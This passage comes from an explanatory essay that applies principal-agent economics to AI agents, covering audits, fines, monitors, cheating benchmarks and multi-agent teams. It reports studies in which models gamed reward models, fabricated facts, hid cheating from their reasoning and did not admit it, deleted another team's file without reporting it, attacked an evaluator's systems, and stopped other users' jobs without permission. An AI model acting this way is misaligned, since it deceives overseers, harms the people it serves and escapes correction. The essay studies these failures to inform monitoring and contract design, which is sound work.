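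No run isolates the effect of the solver's penalty. Under the binary rewards, the solver lost nothing when caught and the auditor stayed active, as theory predicts. But those rewards also gave the auditor a point for every test that a correct program passed and never took points away, so it had an incentive to keep writing tests whatever the solver's penalty was. The profile with the harsher penalty of 1.8 doesn't isolate the effect either, because it also changed the reward for wrong programs that the auditor missed, and the controller never kept it for a whole run.

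A proper test of whether penalties crowd out monitoring would train several auditor-solver pairs with the same rewards for each auditor but different penalties for each solver, then compare how often the auditors wrote tests. No one has done this yet, so the evidence for crowding out comes from theory and studies of people.

The two fixed runs suggest that auditing and a penalty are both necessary. The run with binary rewards had auditing but no penalty, and the run with default rewards had a penalty but almost no auditing. In both runs, about 60% of answers to the held-out tasks were still wrong.

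### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

An audit rate can't drift if it is fixed in advance and software picks the answers to audit at random. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used audits of this kind to compare frequent small fines with rare large ones. The researchers trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters to score well with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. The average score from two larger reward models served as a stand-in for true quality.

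Without audits, the models learned to game the smaller reward models, which couldn't check facts. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained with it invented information about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions. Another gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and models trained with it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the model, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

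In the audit experiment, the researchers replaced the ordinary score of randomly chosen answers with the true-quality score and deducted a fine if the two scores differed too much. They varied the audit rate and the size of the fine but kept the product of the two constant. Becker's theory predicts that these combinations deter risk-neutral offenders equally. Two other AI models then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than those it gave before this training.

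| Audit rate | Size of fine | Trained model's answer judged better |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | About 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare, severe audits reduced gaming but barely improved the answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to how training adjusts a model in proportion to the gap between its actual and expected scores. One very large fine can therefore outweigh many ordinary scores and train the model poorly, even though a model can't go bankrupt. The strongest negative training signal was −28.7 when audits were rare and −7.5 when they were frequent.

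The way a training method handles scores could change this result. Wang and colleagues didn't rescale theirs, but some methods divide the scores in each group of attempts by their spread. If the attempts in a group earn only two different scores, dividing by the spread removes the effect of the size of the gap between them, so a fine of 100 has the same effect as a fine of 1.

More frequent audits also gave the model more true-quality scores to learn from, which could improve its answers even without fines. Wang and colleagues tested this at the 5% rate. Audits without fines raised the result to only 68.0%, so the fine seems to have mattered at that rate. They didn't run the same test at 20%. They trained three models for each combination in the table, so the comparison is more reliable than one based on single runs, but much larger models may behave differently.

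Targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever two reward models disagreed about it by more than a set amount, did about as much good per audit as random ones. But the two reward models disagreed more as training went on, so the audit rate rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%. A small surplus of answers also fell just below the threshold, much like the surplus of pollution readings just below the legal limit in Gujarat. The margin of error is too wide to rule out chance, but the pattern is a reason to prefer random audits when a model could learn what triggers an audit.

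The same study tested whether a model benefits when the reward model scoring its work was built from the same base model. These related reward models scored its answers about 0.1 standard deviations higher than unrelated ones did. The advantage didn't grow with training, so the models didn't learn to exploit related reward models any more than unrelated ones. All the reward models had been trained on the same examples, though, and related monitors trained on different data might share more blind spots. Training the reward models on more examples made a much larger difference than choosing unrelated ones.

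The quality of the check matters in programming too. *hacktrace* (2026) describes training runs that deducted points according to a detector's estimate that a program cheated. With a detector that looked only at the program's text, 5.6% of the programs that passed their tests were cheating. With a better detector, the figure was 2.2%, and honest programs passed more often. But both detectors made more mistakes during training than on ordinary test examples. The share of honest programs they rated as more likely cheating than not rose from 7% to 17% for one detector and from 3% to 9% for the other. A developer that measures false alarms only before training will underestimate how much a penalty harms honest work.

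Wang and colleagues also warn that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide misbehaviour rather than give it up.

### Threats and bonuses in the instructions

A company that can't retrain a model can still warn it of a penalty for bad work. Researchers have studied how language models behave in principal-agent games since at least *Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023), but the models of that year are now far out of date.

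*Incentive-Responsive Agents*, published in November 2026, proposes a measure called incentive elasticity:

elasticity = (percentage change in return)/(percentage change in the incentive).

The return is the value of an agent's successful work divided by its cost. If a 10% larger bonus raised the return by 5%, the elasticity would be 0.5. The paper estimates elasticities close to zero for bonuses and salaries, and about 1 for a cut in the agent's authority to use tools. These estimates come from a simulation in which the paper's equations determine how an agent responds to pay, so they are not evidence of how a real model would respond.

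The paper also reports a small test on real models, with 60 tasks such as finding a meeting time or combining facts from several documents. A model told that its bonus and continued employment depended on success solved 86.7% of the tasks, compared with 90.0% under neutral instructions, a difference that could easily be chance. Giving the more valuable tasks to a larger model, and allowing a second try after a failed check, raised success to 100%, but the larger model did most of the work, so the improvement wasn't a response to an incentive.

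The test could have missed a moderate effect. The models solved nearly all the tasks in three of the four groups under either set of instructions, which left only 15 scheduling tasks with room for improvement. They also made almost no false claims of success, so the test can't show whether a threat would reduce gaming.

Other experiments also suggest that words alone are a weak incentive. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a small model, Mistral 7B, rated its motivation before a task higher when its instructions mentioned punishment (86 on average, up from 81), but its performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 4.99. A vendor that asked the model whether the threat had worked would have got a misleading answer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether seven models wrote better essays, proposals and translations when success would bring about an outcome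 they preferred, such as saving more lives in a particular country. It reports a gap between the models' preferences and their performance.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that threatening three AI models with shutdown barely changed how often they cheated, from 68% of trials without the threat to 67% with it. Repeated failure and criticism raised the rate to 86%, so pressure can make gaming worse. A cue based on the criminological idea of a guardian, someone whose presence discourages crime, reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97% to 75% but made no clear difference to the other two models. The researchers chose most of these comparisons after seeing their main results, so the findings need to be replicated.

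Instructions can matter more when a penalty is part of the task itself. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that reminders about goals and performance measures barely changed how much models manipulated others. Incentives had a larger effect when they changed the payoffs, as in a bargaining game that subtracted an expected penalty from the model's earnings. A model in such a game is instructed to earn as much as it can, and the penalty makes manipulation a worse way to do that. A vendor's warning about a lost contract doesn't change the task in this way unless the model's instructions make keeping the contract part of its goal.

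## Tests of AI agents that cheat, check each other or delegate

If a warning about a lost contract barely changes how an AI agent works, a firm that uses the agent depends on the habits it learned in training. Several organisations now measure how often agents cheat, and two recent studies examine agents that divide the work or act for different people.

### How often agents cheat

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests covers reward hacking, AI researchers' name for gaming by a model. The test gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which each model cheated. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect.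 One agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so the rates of two models from one developer can differ almost eightfold. A seller that advertised Neon but secretly served Flash could be selling much less honest work.

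Two models with the same average cheating rate over 25 scenarios can behave very differently. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A buyer could avoid giving the first model that kind of task, but would have to monitor the second on every task.

Opus 5.5 cheated almost three times as often on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as on Gray Swan's test. It had an 11% chance of cheating on CheatBench, compared with 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, the next lowest, and 78% for Grok (IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*).

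The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five slightly older models on hacking exercises with strict rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

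How often agents cheat also depends on the task. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking* found that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated less at chess and noughts and crosses when they had a viable alternative. In *CS2881r Week 8 When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, four older models often cheated on an impossible programming task even when their instructions forbade it. AISI once set an impossible exercise by accident, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's own systems. A vendor that sets impossible deadlines or contradictory requirements may therefore get more cheating than a published score suggests.

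### From test scores to contract work

In the inspection game, workers game more when the vendor inspects less. An AI agent can't respond this way if it doesn't learn between tasks and has no information about inspections. It's a reasonable approximation to treat such an agent's behavior as unaffected by the vendor's choices, like the weather, although Tsebelis called it a fallacy to treat an opponent this way. The vendor can estimate how often the agent games and inspect if the expected loss from gaming exceeds the cost of inspection.

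With the earlier numbers, an inspection costs 5 cents and catching a gamed task saves $1, so inspections pay for themselves if the agent games more than 5% of tasks. If Gray Swan's rates applied to its work, the vendor would leave GPT-6.2 Astra unchecked and lose 0.8 cents per task, but would check everything from Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 5 cents per task. Leaving aside the cost of redoing bad work, the vendor should pay up to 4.2 cents more per task for the more honest model. A penalty on the agent isn't part of this calculation.

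The rates in these tests probably don't apply directly to ordinary work, which may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than a test designed to detect cheating. If only one task in ten offers a shortcut, a model that takes 8% of shortcuts games 0.8% of tasks. But an agent may do thousands of tasks. At 0.8%, it has about a 55% chance of gaming at least one of 100 independent tasks. Gray Swan recommends a rate very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day.

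A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, according to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but a model could still notice that a situation looks artificial. The ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to which models to try first. Before relying on a model without inspections, a vendor should measure the model's gaming rate on a random sample of the vendor's own tasks.

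Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. By contrast, 72% of cheating episodes in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), as quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), included an explicit rationale. The two studies used different models and tasks, and even at 72%, a monitor that read only the reasoning would miss more than a quarter of episodes.

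AISI instead used a language model to read each agent's whole record of reasoning and actions. It adjusted this monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on known cases of cheating, but still treats the cheating rates it found as minimums. A vendor that runs its own agents can keep such records, but a developer that buys only the finished work usually can't see them and would need a contract that gives it access.

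### Agents that delegate to agents

Many AI systems contain a small supply chain, in which a supervising agent divides a job, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that economists' models of employers and workers apply to such systems when two conditions hold.

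The first condition is hidden information. Each agent can hold only a limited amount of text in its working memory, and the supervisor doesn't automatically receive what its subordinates have read. The supervisor can't deduce a subordinate's behaviour from its parameters, even if it can read them. It usually sees a short explanation of a decision, not the reasoning behind it. Sending everything to the supervisor would reveal some of this information, but reading it all would take much of the time that delegation saves.

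The second condition is that the agents' goals diverge. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived people or acted against instructions, particularly when they faced replacement. If a subordinate has its own goal and knows something the supervisor doesn't, distorting its report may serve that goal.

They distinguish two problems. Adverse selection is the difficulty of telling a good agent from a bad one before hiring it, and the remedy is better screening. Gray Swan's ranking is one such screening tool. Moral hazard arises after the supervisor has assigned the work, and the remedies are monitoring and rewards tied to results, though a subordinate agent's reward would have to be a training score.

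### Do the agents have goals?

The main objection is that an apparently diverging goal may be a mistake or an effect of the agent's instructions. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying intent to deceive. Some of the models it tested described forbidden actions as allowed, which AISI thinks could reflect a misunderstanding. An agent told to free up space might delete another team's file because it doesn't realise that anyone needs it. Experiments that threaten a model with replacement can also create the conflict that researchers then observe.

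METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention, including 25 with elements of deception as well as overreach. Somebody had to notice and record each case, so the list shows that such behaviour happens but not how often.

The objection affects what a penalty can achieve. If an agent cheated because it misunderstood a rule, its owner can reword the rule, and a penalty adds little. If it cheated because cheating earned high scores in training, changing the scores should reduce the cheating. A supervisor could tell these cases apart by stating the rule more clearly in some runs and making the shortcut less rewarding in others.

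The principal-agent account also leaves out a common way for delegation to fail. Agents that share a goal and follow instructions can still produce bad work if nobody is responsible for checking it as a whole.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

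The agents could not both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the budget. The test group had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The budget covered treatment for at most 14, so at least half of the sepsis patients would go untreated. The researchers measured which goal the agents favoured.

The team had a project manager, who divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, who couldn't message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models.

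A second task was to recommend news articles that would attract many readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's behaviour alone, or in a team on one task, was therefore a poor predictor of how it behaved in a team on another task.

The next table shows how much safer the results were than the basic team's, averaged over the five models after adjusting for differences between them. The figures are percentage-point differences in the share of sepsis cases caught or of recommended articles free of misinformation.

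| | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work. Each helped in some cases, but only the combination helped reliably. Even with both, Opus 4.6 was about 8 points behind the single agent on the news task.

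Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried review by separate reviewers, by fellow programmers, and by the manager. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these closed the gap on the sepsis task.

To find out why, they had another model read the agents' records. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they discovered this, they were also less likely to fix it, and some ignored the problem or left it to another agent. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. On the news task, they accounted for only 16%, which could be due to chance.

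This explanation is less certain than the gap. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, but not the testing or fixing. The model that read the records knew each run's final result, which could have influenced its judgement, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. All the agents were Claude models, so other developers' models might behave differently.

### When each party leaves checking to the other

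A vendor and a worker can fall into the same pattern, where the worker assumes a reviewer will catch any serious mistake and the reviewer assumes an experienced worker has been careful. The lawyers in *Lacey* made similar assumptions about each other's citations.

For people and firms, this can happen even when everyone would suffer from a fault. Suppose a fault will cost each of n parties D unless at least one of them pays c for a check. In a mixed equilibrium, each party is indifferent between checking and hoping that someone else will, so the chance that none of the other parties checks must equal c/D. The chance that nobody checks at all is then

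(c/D)^(n/(n−1)).

If a check costs 20 cents and the fault would cost each party $1, there is a 4% chance that nobody checks when there are two parties and a 16% chance when there are nine, the size of the software team. Passing part of the loss down to the worker would also reduce the vendor's own loss from the fault.

The agents had no money at stake, and Srinivasan and colleagues think they mostly stayed within their assigned tasks, which is usually what a user wants. But the remedy may still be relevant to contracts. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap. Naming one programmer as responsible worked much better. A contract that makes every firm responsible for quality may likewise achieve less than one that names who must test the finished product.

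The named party also needs to see the whole product and have the power to change it. A worker who rates one answer at a time can't tell whether a batch of 10,000 ratings is sound. Passing a penalty down to that worker may discourage careless ratings, but it makes them responsible for a batch they can't inspect.

The study also had agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, such as one that wanted to get around sanctions. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote proposals that another model judged less ethical than a single agent's. When an ethics lead was added outside the normal chain of command, the teams' proposals were rated more ethical than the single agent's. Like the Gujarat auditors after the plants could no longer choose or pay them, the ethics lead didn't answer to those whose work it checked.

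### One agent for each customer

Agents in a commercial supply chain usually act for different firms. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to this situation by comparing one agent that served several users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. It tested five models, each on at least some of the 77 scenarios, in which the users had to share something scarce. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could communicate.

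| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI models | Value of completed work, relative to the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code to a project | Value of added code, relative to the best plan | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

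In a fourth setting, the users placed a group food order or booked a trip, and one of them made a special request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The reasons varied. With the shared budget, many agents in larger groups did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four users to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Groups usually got better results when agents did this, so a buyer that measured only total output might reward it.

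Information also got lost between agents. In the group orders, other agents had almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But when that agent committed to the purchase, it had the message in its working memory only 47% to 67% of the time. A model judged that Opus 5 agents also made unsupported claims about people in 58% of episodes, but the researchers hadn't checked the model's judgements against human ones. A supplier's warning or certificate may likewise be false, or may reach a buyer's agent without affecting its decision.

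The best remedy depended on the cause. With the shared budget, adding an agent to direct the others improved results. In the group orders, Opus 5 agents honoured the request 47% of the time when only one lead agent could place the order, about the same as the 46% achieved by running the failed attempt again. Software that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%. This is a simple form of commitment, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent acts on what it reads. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate across all scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

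In the scenarios Paliskara and colleagues tested, users wanted the same scarce resource, but none gained by selling bad work to another. The results therefore don't show that a supply chain should use one agent for everyone. An agent that acted for both a data vendor and its client would have a conflict of interest when it found a fault in the data.

### How to test pass-through with agents

Neither team study penalised an agent, so neither shows what happens when one agent passes a penalty to another. A direct test would need a worker, a vendor and a developer. The worker, a model, would write programs and could save effort with a shortcut that passes the visible tests but doesn't solve the problem. The vendor, a second model, would decide whether to run a fuller set of tests before delivery. The developer would be software that checks a random 5% of deliveries, so that the checking rate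 stays fixed. Training would deduct points from each model's score for the effort or testing it used and for any penalties.

Pass-through charges the worker and also relieves the vendor of part of its loss, so an experiment that changed only the pass-through share would mix up the two effects. Experimenters could separate them with four conditions, because they can charge one model without relieving the other. The predictions below use the formulas and numbers from the three-party example, with 30% of each fine at stake.

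| Condition | Inspection rate | Gaming rate | Share of tasks that reach the developer gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker not charged, vendor bears the whole fine | 10% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Worker charged, vendor still bears the whole fine | 2.7% | 5% | 4.9% |
| Worker not charged, vendor relieved of 30% | 10% | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Worker charged, vendor relieved of 30% (pass-through) | 2.7% | 7.1% | 6.9% |

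In theory, charging the worker reduces inspections without changing the gaming rate, and relieving the vendor of penalties increases gaming without changing the inspection rate. The people in Rauhut's experiment didn't settle at the predicted rates, and trained models might not either. If charging the worker reduced gaming while the vendor kept inspecting, passing penalties down would work better than the theory predicts.

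An experiment would need about 2,000 independent tasks per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between gaming rates of 5% and 7.1% at the usual standard of statistical significance. If inspections cost four times as much, the predicted rates would be 20% and 29%, and about 400 tasks per condition would be enough. But copies of one model share their shortcuts, so their results aren't independent. The experimenters would have to train several pairs of models separately in each condition and compare the averages of the pairs.

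In other conditions, the experimenters could cap the points the worker can lose, to imitate a data worker with little money, or make the developer's checks wrongly reject some honest programs. They should also record how often the worker openly declines a problem, so that they don't mistake refusals for honest work.
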